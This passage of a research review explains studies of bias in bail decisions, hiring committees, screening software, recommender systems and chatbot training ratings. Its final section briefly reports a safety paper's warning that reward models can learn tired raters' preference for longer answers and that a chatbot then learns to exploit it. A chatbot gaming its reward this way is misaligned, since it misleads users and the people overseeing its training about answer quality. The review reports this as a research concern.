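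| Overall release rate | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| Share of released people who offend | 24.3% | 32.7% | |

The raw gap is 8 points and the like-for-like gap is 6. The other 2 points arise because more people in group B would offend, and the judge releases such people less often in both groups.

A researcher sees only the last two rows. But if she also knew each group's risk, she could recover the first row:

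$$P(\text{released} \mid \text{would not offend}) = \frac{\text{release rate} \times (1 - \text{offending rate among released})}{1 - \text{risk}}$$

For group A this is 0.74 × 0.757 / 0.70 = 0.80, and for group B it is 0.66 × 0.673 / 0.60 = 0.74. A similar formula gives the second row. The problem therefore requires estimating only two numbers, 30% and 40%.

If a judge released everyone, the offending rate in each group would be that group's risk. No judge does this, but some come close. Suppose one judge releases 74% of group A, and 24.3% of those released offend. A more lenient judge releases 87%, and 27.2% of those released offend. The offending rate rises by 2.9 points when the release rate rises by 13. Extending this line another 13 points, to a 100% release rate, gives a risk of about 30%. This works only if the two judges see the same mix of defendants, which is why random assignment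 of cases to judges matters.

In New York City, supervising judges rotate bail judges through courtrooms and shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant meets. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull started with all 1,458,056 arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. They dropped some cases, including those that ended at the arraignment, which left 595,186 cases involving 367,434 defendants and 268 judges.

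Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Comparing cases from the same court and period reduced the gap from 7.2 points to 6.8. To estimate each group's risk of misconduct, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, using three kinds of curve. The curve that gave the lowest estimate of discrimination put the risk at 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. On that estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, remained between people with the same potential for misconduct. The other two curves gave 5.4 points, or 79%. The headline finding that about two-thirds of the gap is discrimination is therefore near the low end of the estimates.

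On the cautious estimate, 87% of the judges discriminated against Black defendants. Closing the gap would have meant releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year. Newly appointed judges and more lenient judges discriminated less.

Analysts of such records usually control for everything in the file. When the researchers added controls for criminal history, type of charge and other details to their own method, the like-for-like gap shrank by 17%. The original figure may still be accurate, because if judges give too much weight to a charge that Black defendants face more often, controlling for the charge hides the resulting discrimination.

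### What the estimate depends on

The extrapolation is the most obvious weak point. In the invented case, with groups of equal size, the like-for-like gap is 6 points if group B's risk is estimated at 40%, about 4 points if it is estimated at 45%, and about 7 if it is estimated at 35%.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull offer two good reasons to trust their curves. First, they tried the same extrapolation on a prediction of misconduct calculated from the files. They had this prediction for detained defendants too, so they could compare the results with the true averages, and the results were close. Second, they calculated how wrong the curves would have to be for the average discrimination to disappear. If white defendants' risk was 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6%, eight points above the cautious estimate.

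The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by choosing whom to release, and that researchers know what judges are supposed to prevent. New York told judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, but the main analysis also counted rearrests. Counting only missed court dates gave similar results.

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of risk because it depends on the police. If officers are more likely to arrest Black people who commit a new crime than others who do, the records exaggerate Black defendants' risk and the method underestimates discrimination by judges. Comparing defendants of similar risk also doesn't account for why risk differs between groups. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods or discrimination in jobs and housing could have raised Black defendants' risk long before the hearing, and the method would count the resulting disparity in judges' decisions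 as legitimate.

### Separating bias from statistical discrimination

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull modelled judges' decisions to find out why they discriminated. In the model, each judge receives a noisy signal of whether a defendant would offend. She combines it with the average risk for the defendant's race to estimate the probability of offending, and releases anyone whose probability is below her cutoff. A judge is racially biased if she uses different cutoffs for Black and white defendants. She discriminates statistically if she uses the same cutoff but her predictions differ by race, either because average risk differs or because the signals are less precise for one race.

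The records alone don't determine this model, because they contain only two numbers per judge for each race, a release rate and a misconduct rate, while the model has a cutoff and a skill level for every judge, plus the average risk. The researchers therefore assumed that cutoffs and skill follow a bell-shaped distribution across judges (on suitable scales), and fitted that distribution rather than each judge separately.

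The fitted model contained both sources of discrimination. At the cutoff for release, white defendants had a 65.1% risk of misconduct and Black defendants 57.6%, so judges accepted more risk when releasing white defendants. The difference of 7.4 percentage points has a standard error of 3.8, so the evidence for it is borderline. Black defendants also had a higher average risk, which increased discrimination against them, and less precise risk signals, which reduced it. Judges rely more on a group's average risk when signals are less precise, and because the average for Black defendants was below the cutoff, this led to more releases.

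These forces interact, so nobody can assign each one a separate share of the gap. In simulations, removing the bias by releasing more Black defendants turned a 4.7-point gap against them into a 4.2-point gap in their favour. Removing it by releasing fewer white defendants left a 0.6-point gap in Black defendants' favour.

"Bias" in this model also combines prejudice with mistaken belief. A judge who overestimates Black defendants' risk behaves the same as one who knows the risk and sets a stricter cutoff for them. The study can show that accurate prediction doesn't explain everything, but separating prejudice from mistaken belief would require something like Bohren and colleagues' questions about beliefs. The judges also saw a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the results describe judges who already had some advice.

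### Learning the smallest correction

An auditor who finds a disparity may want to tell the decision-makers what to change. Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, train a small neural network to suggest the change. One part of the network imitates the observed decisions. A second part adds a correction, and together they model a "desired" decision-maker. The researchers call the difference between the observed and desired decision-makers a representational disparity, because they assume the two picture the same applicant differently.

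Training minimises

$$aA + bB + cC + dD$$

where $A$ is the gap in outcomes between groups under the desired decisions, $B$ is the size of the correction, $C$ is the error in imitating the observed decisions, and $D$ is the error in predicting outcomes from decisions. Large values of $c$ and $d$ keep the network faithful to the data. In the experiments $a$ was 0.99 and $b$ was 0.01, so the network put closing the gap first and then kept the correction small.

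In the simplest case, the decision depends only on group membership and the outcome only on the decision. Suppose an agency approves 40% of the protected group and 60% of everyone else. The network works in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of approvals to rejections:

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} = 0.405 + 0.405 = 0.81$$

Adding 0.81 to the protected group's log-odds raises its approval rate to 60% and closes the gap. Ravishankar and colleagues prove that the network learns this correction if it starts from suitable values.

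The method is more useful when a disparity continues after the decision. Suppose an agency gives out housing vouchers, but landlords turn away minority applicants even when they have one. Giving vouchers to minority applicants and others at equal rates would leave a gap in who gets housing. The desired decision-maker therefore has to give vouchers to minority applicants at a higher rate.

The researchers tested this on three real datasets, comparing groups by age in German Credit and Heritage Health and by gender in Adult, which records incomes. They compared their network with an older method that only makes decisions independent of group membership. The table gives the remaining gap in outcomes, in percentage points.

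| Dataset | Unfair outcomes add to the gap: new method | Older method | Outcomes add nothing: new method | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.9 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Adult | 7.0 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Heritage Health | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The new method did much better than the older one when outcomes were themselves unfair, and about as well otherwise. On the Adult dataset, changing only the decisions could not have removed the whole gap. In all three datasets, the new method's decisions also matched the original decisions more often than the older method's did.

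However, none of the datasets contains a decision followed by a separate outcome, so the researchers treated the existing labels as human decisions and generated the outcomes themselves. In Adult, the "decision" is whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, which no single person decided. The experiments show that the optimisation works, but they don't show that a loan officer or a housing agency would follow such a correction, or that the gap would close if they did.

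### Who decides what is desired

Ravishankar and colleagues chose equal outcomes across groups, a form of demographic parity, as the goal, and the network finds a small correction that reaches it. It doesn't discover how a fair person would decide. On the Adult data, the correction relied mostly on whether a man was recorded as a husband, because 45% of husbands had the high-income label and only 9% of other men did. In one run it lowered husbands' log-odds by 0.70, which narrowed the gap between men and women, but nothing in the data indicated that anyone had judged husbands too generously.

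The size of the correction depends on the auditor's goal. In the invented bail case, an auditor who wants equal release rates could raise both of group B's rates by 8 points, but among people who would not offend, the judge would then release 82% of group B and 80% of group A. An auditor who wants equal treatment of people who would behave the same way would raise the rates by only 6 points and accept a remaining gap in overall release rates. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found the same conflict when they simulated quotas for New York's judges. Quotas that closed the gap in overall release rates left white defendants nearly 2 points less likely to be released than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

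After an auditor has chosen equal approval rates as the goal, someone still has to decide which group's rate should change. An agency that approves 40% of one group and 60% of another could close the gap by approving more of the first or rejecting more of the second. In the experiments, the network sometimes raised the lower rate and sometimes lowered the higher one, depending only on how the researchers had split the data for training and testing.

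## Calculating how biased scoring changes who is selected

A committee with two jobs to fill has to rank candidates against each other, whereas a loan officer can approve every applicant who seems likely to repay. If the committee undervalues candidates from one group, their places go to someone else. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models how this affects the quality of the people chosen. Implicit bias is an unconscious attitude towards a group that affects how people judge its members.

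In the model, every candidate has a true score, which stands for how well they would perform. The committee sees the true scores of group Y but only a fraction $b$ of the true scores of group X:

$$\text{perceived score} = \begin{cases} b \times \text{true score} & \text{for group X} \\ \text{true score} & \text{for group Y} \end{cases}$$

Here $b$ lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means no bias. (Kleinberg and Raghavan instead divide X's scores by a number $\beta$ greater than 1, so $b = 1/\beta$.) The committee picks the candidates with the highest perceived scores.

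### What the Rooney Rule does

The Rooney Rule requires at least one finalist from an underrepresented group. America's National Football League adopted it in 2002 for hiring head coaches, and companies including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted versions of it. If all the finalists come from Y, the committee must replace the lowest-ranked one with its highest-ranked candidate from X, but the rule does not change the committee's bias.

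Take a committee with two places and $b = 0.6$. The Y candidates have true scores of 9 and 7.

| X's true scores | What the committee sees | True total without the rule | True total with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 6 and 4.8 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 and 2.4 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 9 + 5 = 14 |

In the top row, the bias had excluded the best candidate, and the rule selects her. In the bottom row, the committee had picked the right people despite its bias, so the rule makes the result worse.

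With these Y scores, the rule helps when X's best true score is between 7 and 11.7. Below 7, the Y candidate who loses the place is better than the X candidate who gets it. Above 11.7, the committee sees a score above 7 and chooses the X candidate even without the rule. With a milder bias of $b = 0.9$, the range shrinks to between 7 and 7.8.

The committee can't see the benefit in its own scores. In the top row, it thinks the rule lowered the total from 16 to 15, but the true total rose by 3. Similarly, in the simulations of hiring quotas in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), when bias was severe, quality as measured by the biased scores fell sharply as the quota grew. An organisation that judges a quota by biased scores will overestimate how much the quota lowers quality.

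### When the rule helps on average

An organisation has to adopt the rule before it knows who will apply, so Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated the average effect. Let $X_1$ be the best true score in X and $Y_k$ the true score of the lowest-ranked of $k$ finalists from Y. The rule raises expected quality when

$$E[X_1 \mid bX_1 < Y_k] \;>\; E[Y_k \mid bX_1 < Y_k]$$

The condition after each bar limits the comparison to cases where the rule changes the outcome.

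They assumed that both groups' true scores follow the same power law, in which the chance of scoring at least $t$ is $t^{-(1+\delta)}$. Under such a law, a few scores are far larger than the rest, as with scientists' citation counts or authors' book sales. At $\delta = 1$, one candidate in four scores at least 2 and one in a hundred scores at least 10.

The calculation is simplest when bias is so extreme that the committee ranks everyone in Y above everyone in X. At $\delta = 1$, the second-best Y candidate is worth half as much as the best, on average. If X has $\alpha$ times as many candidates as Y, its best candidate is worth $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times as much as Y's best. With two finalists, the rule therefore helps when $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is more than a half, or when X has more than a quarter as many candidates as Y. For any $\delta$, the condition is

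$$\alpha > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}$$

With less extreme bias, the rule needs a larger pool of X candidates. These thresholds come from putting $\delta = 1$ and two finalists into Kleinberg and Raghavan's full formula, which assumes a large number of applicants:

| X applicants per 100 Y applicants | The rule raises average quality when |
|---|---|
| 100 | $b$ is below 0.54 |
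| 50 | $b$ is below 0.35 |
| 30 | $b$ is below 0.11 |
| 25 or fewer | Never |

With equal groups and $b = 0.6$, as in the worked example, the rule slightly lowers average quality. When it changes the outcome, the new finalist is better than the old one 54% of the time, but average quality is 6% lower. Losses can be large because the Y candidate who drops out is occasionally exceptional, while gains are limited because an X candidate who was much better would have become a finalist despite the bias.

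With three finalists instead of two, the new finalist is worth 10% more on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more.

Whether the rule helps also depends on how true scores are distributed, which organisations rarely know. With 30 X applicants per 100 Y applicants and $b = 0.1$, the rule helps at $\delta = 1$ but hurts at $\delta = 0.5$. If scores have an upper limit and the groups are equal in size, the rule helps for almost any level of bias once there are enough applicants, because both groups then have candidates near that limit.

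Reserving one place is a crude correction when the list is long. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) instead sets a minimum share of X candidates at every point down a ranking. This works without an estimate of $b$, because multiplying all of X's scores by the same number leaves X's candidates in the right order relative to each other. The bias therefore changes only how many X candidates the committee selects. If the groups have the same distribution of true scores, the right number is on average proportional to X's share of applicants. On scores from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, with simulated bias, these minimums recovered nearly all the lost quality.

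### Evaluators who learn from the results

A committee that hires every year might notice that X candidates do better than it expected. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020) added this kind of learning to the model in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term*. The committee's $b$ varies from round to round around an average of $a/(a+d)$, where $d$ is fixed. After each round, the committee learns its finalists' true total and multiplies $a$ by the true total divided by their perceived total.

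In the worked example, let $a = 3$ and $d = 2$, so the average $b$ is 0.6. Without the rule, the committee picks two Y candidates and sees the scores it expected, so it learns nothing. With the rule, it expects a total of 15 and gets 19, so $a$ rises to 3.8 and the average $b$ to 0.66. It learns even when X's best score is 5 and the rule lowers its total by 2 points, because it expected that candidate to score 3.

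Celis and colleagues proved two limits on the average $b$ after $t$ rounds, here written $E[b_t]$. With the rule,

$$E[b_t] \ge \left(1 - \frac{1 - E[b_1]}{1 + C_1\, t\rho/(k-\ell+1)}\right)\left(1 - e^{-t\rho/16}\right)$$

Without it, if true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are enough applicants,

$$E[b_t] \le E[b_1] + C_2\,\frac{t \ln n}{n(1-\rho)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants, $\rho$ is X's share of them, $k$ is the number of finalists, $\ell$ is the number of places reserved for X, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The first formula doesn't depend on $n$, so a committee under the rule keeps learning however many people apply. In the second, the most the committee can learn in a given number of rounds falls by a factor of 50 when the number of applicants rises from 100 to 10,000. With that many applicants, a biased committee without the rule can nearly always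 fill its places from Y, so it has little chance to learn that it undervalues applicants from X.

The model is optimistic because the committee always sees true performance and never finds X candidates worse than it expected. To see how real people learn, Celis and colleagues had 76 online participants choose 10 coloured tiles out of 100 in each of 25 rounds. Half the tiles were blue and showed only about two-thirds of their true value. Participants saw the true values after choosing and earned more for higher ones. The researchers required 39 of the participants to pick at least one blue tile in each round.

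| Last 15 rounds | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tiles chosen (about 5 would be ideal) | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| True value, as a share of what an informed player would get | 87% | 89% |

Participants under the rule picked more blue tiles than other participants did, even after the researchers subtracted the one they were required to pick. But their choices were worth slightly less, so the experiment supports the claim about representation better than any claim about quality. Also, the bias was in the displayed numbers rather than in participants' minds, and people may find it easier to correct a misleading number than their own opinion of a candidate.

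### People who belong to several groups

In *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) model people who face more than one bias by multiplying the bias factors. Someone who belongs to both a group with $b = 0.9$ and a group with $b = 0.8$ has a combined $b$ of 0.72. They found that setting a separate minimum number of selections for each group can fail badly when biases combine this way.

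In a hypothetical example, a committee fills 200 places from 400 applicants: 100 minority women, 100 other women, 100 minority men and 100 other men. True scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each group, so the best choice is the top 50 from each, with a total true score of 150. The committee is extremely biased against both women and minorities, and has to select at least 100 women and at least 100 minority applicants.

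It takes all 100 majority men, then meets both minimums at once by taking all 100 minority women. Nobody else gets a place. Women and minorities each have exactly their proportional share, but the true total is only 100, two-thirds of the best possible.

Other minimums would do better, but Mehrotra and colleagues proved that in a case like this no pair of separate minimums can recover more than about eight-ninths of the best total. Setting a minimum for each combination, here 50 from each of the four groups, recovers nearly all of it when there are many applicants, and doesn't require knowing $b$. But each combination must contain enough people, which is hard to achieve with five or six overlapping groups and ten places.

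### When evaluations are noisy instead of biased

A committee may judge one group's candidates less precisely without undervaluing them, perhaps because it has less experience with them. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models this by adding random error to each candidate's true score, with more error for one group.

Suppose two equally large groups, X and Y, both have true scores that average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The committee sees Y's scores exactly, but sees X's with random errors that also have a standard deviation of 10. If it selects everyone who appears to score at least 65, it takes 6.7% of Y and 14.4% of X, because the errors lift more X candidates above 65 than they push below it. The selected candidates' true scores average 69 in Y and 61 in X.

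If the committee instead selects 10.6% of each group, it fills the same number of places and the average true score of those selected rises from 63.7 to 64.8. Emelianov and colleagues proved that, in their model, equal selection rates always raise quality when the committee chooses once. If it shortlists people and then learns their true scores, equal rates at the first stage can lower quality for some shortlist lengths, though these losses are much smaller than the gains at other lengths.

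Equal selection rates thus help under both bias and noise, but they give X more places under bias and fewer in this example of noise. A committee that selects X at a higher rate may be judging X inaccurately rather than favouring it.

### What happens after the shortlist

Kleinberg and Raghavan's calculation covers who becomes a finalist but not who is hired. In the worked example, if the committee interviewed both finalists and learned nothing new, it would still see scores of 9 and 6 and would hire the Y candidate.

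Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied this step with records of about 800,000 applicants to eight American technology firms. They trained models on past decisions to estimate how recruiters and hiring managers would score each applicant. They then simulated shortlists with equal numbers of men and women for jobs where most applicants were men.

Women made up 31% of applicants and 50% of the simulated shortlists, but only 41% of those who passed the next stage, and 36% in engineering and technical jobs. This drop could happen even if managers were unbiased. An equal shortlist drawn from fewer women needs a lower cut-off for them, so a manager who looks for the same things as the recruiter will tend to rank those women lower. The shortlist's gender balance would carry through to the next stage if the manager and recruiter used unrelated criteria, but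 equal shortlists would not change who passed if their criteria were identical.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore suggest shortlisting strong candidates whom the manager would probably overlook. In their simulations, this made the final group more diverse with little loss of quality. But no firm used these shortlists to hire anyone, and the model of managers' decisions was only moderately accurate.

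### If the true scores differ

Apart from the hiring study, these results mostly assume that both groups have the same distribution of true scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that real differences often seem small compared with the effects of bias, and that equal groups are the natural case to study first. But the X scores of 6 and 4.8 that a committee sees might be accurate. The rule would then lower the true total from 16 to 15, and the organisation could not tell from the scores alone whether they were biased.

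It may not even be clear what a true score is. In *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020) analysed scores on the entrance test for New York City's most selective public high schools. Disadvantaged students scored lower than other students in 2016–17, but the two groups' score distributions matched closely if the researchers assumed that disadvantaged students had scored at 88% of their potential.

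Here the "bias" comes from unequal preparation rather than an examiner. A disadvantaged student may have the same potential as a classmate and still know less algebra on the day of the test. Whether the test undervalues her depends on whether the school wants to measure potential or current knowledge. Faenza and colleagues assume equal potential, citing research on gaps between socioeconomic groups, but they can't confirm this from the scores. They recommend extra tuition rather than adjusted scores, partly because adjusting scores by group would face legal obstacles.

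The form of the bias is uncertain too. Adding 49 points to every disadvantaged student's score fitted about as well as dividing the score by 0.88. For a student who scored 500, the first correction gives 549 and the second 568, a difference that could decide whether she gets into her preferred school.

### If the estimate of $b$ is wrong

An organisation could try to undo the bias by dividing X's perceived scores by an estimate of $b$. In the worked example, the committee chooses the best pair, with a total of 19, if the estimate is anywhere from 0.54 to 0.85. A higher estimate corrects too little, and the total stays at 16. If the estimate is lower, the committee overcorrects and takes both X candidates, for a total of 18. The range of estimates that work is wide because the four scores are far apart. In a large pool, many candidates are close to the cut-off, so even a small error will change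 who is selected.

The estimate can easily be wrong by that much. Kleinberg and Raghavan derived a way to estimate $b$ from past hires. If the groups are equally large and X receives 26 of 100 jobs, filled one at a time, their formula gives $b = 0.59$ at $\delta = 1$, 0.50 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 0.71 at $\delta = 2$. If X's true scores are lower, the formula will indicate a bias where none exists.

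Proportional minimums don't require an estimate of $b$, so they are safer when an organisation is confident that the groups are equally good but unsure how biased its evaluators are. If it doubts that the groups are equally good, it needs evidence of how selected candidates later performed, from a measure that the same evaluators didn't produce.

### Why each position needs its own figure

An auditor who has only selection rates can't calculate $b$, but can still measure disparity. The answer depends heavily on whether the auditor pools different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented figures, and 100 applicants from each group for each job:

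| Job | Group X recommended | Group Y recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 75% | 62% | 0.83 |
| Finance | 35% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Both together | 55% | 61% | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the finance job fails it badly. The tool's favourable results for the warehouse job don't help an applicant who wants to work in finance.

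*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real data. The study covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics software, which scores people on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

They then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. After a correction for the number of tests, 10.6% of the positions they could test had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at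 the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

Grouping positions by occupation still hid much of the adverse impact. In management jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 14.7% of positions had adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend auditing each position, and note that official guidance for New York City's law on hiring software appears to pool data across employers.

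The aggregate figure is still useful because many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test, and a small gap that appears in all of them may be detectable only when an auditor combines their data. Combining the data can also create a gap that exists in no single position, if one group applies more often to positions that reject most people. An auditor who calculates both the aggregate and per-position figures can tell these cases apart.

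Bommasani and colleagues followed the same applicants across employers that used one company's screening software. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was about what would be expected by chance. A candidate whom one committee undervalues can usually try another with different biases, but that helps less when the same company's software screens for both. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of the applicants' ability, so they couldn't say whether the software undervalued anyone.

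## Tracing biased clicks and ratings into a trained system

Companies often train screening software on past human decisions. Social networks also learn from clicks, and chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. If a bias affects those choices, the system can learn it and apply it to everyone who uses the system.

### Predicting behaviour or inferring what people want

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so he keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that every bag gets eaten and orders bigger ones. Its predictions are accurate, but he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to.

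They call this an inversion problem. The designer wants to know a mental state, here the owner's preferences, but the data records only behaviour, so the designer has to infer the preferences from it. More data on what the owner eats would only help predict what he will eat next.

The same problem affects systems that imitate experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, so a system trained to predict their diagnoses learns partly from those they made while tired. The researchers knew of no medical system that corrects for this. Developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

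### A model of impulsive and considered choice

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person scrolling through online content, such as short videos, as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video, while the considered self looks ahead. The model treats the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones.

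After each video, she still wants more with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her, but her impulsive self keeps her watching with probability $p$ each time. If a video she wants is worth $v$ on average, and the time it takes is worth $W$ to her elsewhere, then

$$\text{videos watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{value to her} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

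In each formula, the first term covers the videos she wants and the second covers the ones she watches because she can't stop. If the value would be negative, she stays away altogether. With $v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$:

| Change to the videos | $q$ | $p$ | Videos watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| They stay interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| They are harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
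| They are harder still to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only viewing time can't distinguish the second row from the third. The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, and does harm only because it treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction. If it keeps raising $p$, viewing time peaks at 15 videos, when she gets no value from the visit, and she quits if $p$ rises any further.

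Making videos harder to stop watching isn't always bad, because such videos may also be more enjoyable. Viewing time and value can then rise together for a while before they diverge.

### From hurried choices to a biased ranking

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, apply this argument to prejudice. People rely more on stereotypes when they decide quickly, so a system trained on quick choices should favour users' own groups more than one trained on slow choices. They write the chance of a click on a post worth $u$ to the user as

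$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-bg)}}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the post comes from another group and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is larger when people hurry. At $u = 2$, a user clicks on 88% of posts from her own group. She clicks on 86% of equally good posts from the other group if $b = 0.1$, but only 73% if $b = 0.5$. The formula makes sense only for posts that people are more likely than not to click. Below 50%, $u$ is negative, and the same $b$ would raise clicks on the other group's posts. The experiments therefore test the general prediction better than they test this formula.

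Participants chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers had randomly attached names that suggested each recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow-moving timer. Others had five minutes, a warning that this wasn't long, and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The first experiment had 981 participants and the second had 753, all white men.

The researchers then trained one ranking system on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same new participants.

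| Advantage of recommendations from a participant's own group | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, chance of being chosen | 0.9 or 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Experiment 1, position in the system's ranking | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, chance of being chosen | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 2, position in the system's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

(For the first figure, the paper's text gives 1.4 and its regression table 0.9.)

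Experiment 1 fits the prediction. Experiment 2 is harder to interpret, because neither gap in people's choices was statistically significant and the gap was smaller when people were rushed. Yet the system trained on rushed choices showed more favouritism.

Agan and colleagues explain that ranking can magnify a small bias. Suppose ten films are alike except that five have recommenders from the user's own group, and the system gives each of those five a 13.5% chance of being chosen and each of the others 13%. It will rank those five first, so their average position will be 3 and the others' will be 8. A difference of half a percentage point in predicted chance thus produces a difference of five places in average position.

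But ranking magnifies chance differences just as much. Each system in Experiment 2 learned from roughly 260 people, and the significance tests seem to treat the trained systems as fixed. Training on different participants might have produced a different gap. Agan (2025) registered a follow-up under the same title with 3,200 white men and a rushed condition of either five minutes or one minute. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

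A third experiment tested whether a biased ranking affects later choices. When rushed participants saw the films in random order, they favoured their own group by 0.8 points, which wasn't significant. When the order came from a system trained on the rushed choices in Experiment 2, they favoured it by 4.3 points. If a company retrained its system on these choices, the system would learn from a bias that its own ranking had helped to create.

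### Two ranking systems at Facebook

Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts from friends, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey, users reported thinking more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, so News Feed probably learns from more automatic behaviour.

In the main audit, 662 Americans shared their screens on a video call and rated how much they wanted to see each personal post among the first 60 posts in their feed. Interviewers noted the apparent race of each post's author. Among posts that users were equally interested in, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. For comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in the user's interest moved a post up 1.69 places. An audit of 200 users in India found a similar gap of 1.11 places in favor of friends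 of the user's own religion.

People You May Know showed no significant gap in either country. In the United States, the results rule out an advantage of more than about 0.2 places for the user's own race. The Indian sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.8 places.

These results fit the theory, but they don't show that quick choices caused the News Feed gap. The two systems do different jobs, and outsiders can't see what data either one learns from. The comparisons also differ. For News Feed, the researchers compared posts that users equally wanted to see. For People You May Know, they compared people who were equally familiar to the user, but whom the user might not equally want to befriend.

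Friends of the same race may also be closer friends. The News Feed gap remained when the researchers excluded posts from the user's family, but the remaining friends could still differ in closeness. Users may also have hidden their real preferences from the interviewer, although none of the 50 who were asked guessed that the study was about race.

### Correcting for automatic behaviour

A platform can survey a small sample of users about what they want to see, and learn which kinds of post get more or fewer clicks than users' stated interest would predict. It can then adjust the rankings for everyone.

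It can also compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Suppose posts from a user's own group rank 6 places higher in a system trained on how long people linger, and 4 places higher in one trained on comments. A survey rates lingering at 8 out of 10 for automaticity and commenting at 5. A straight line through these two points, extended to zero automaticity, gives a gap of 0.7 places for fully considered choices. But if the relationship flattens out below 5, the gap could stay near 4. *The Inversion Problem* acknowledges that behavioural data can't determine which is correct, so the correction needs a mathematical model of how automaticity works.

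### Ratings that train language models

Companies that train chatbots on ratings have a similar problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are tired, or who can't judge an answer's content, may prefer the longer one. The reward model, which learns from ratings which answers to reward, can learn this preference, and the chatbot then learns to exploit it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit whether working conditions distort ratings, but treats the distortion as plausible but still needing testing. Separately, raters can be wrong about what the AI did.

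Some recent findings concern only the raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised ratings of toxic text to raters' ethnicity and gender. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Such disagreements could lead a trained system to treat users unequally, but they don't show that it does, because training may average them out or magnify them.

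Other studies examine how the ratings affect a trained model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined widely used reward models and traced their biases to imbalances in the answers people preferred in the training data. Across the biases it tested, models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. Horter and colleagues also studied how their simulated biases affected a language model, but they left out examples of stereotyping, so the experiment can't show whether any group was worse off.

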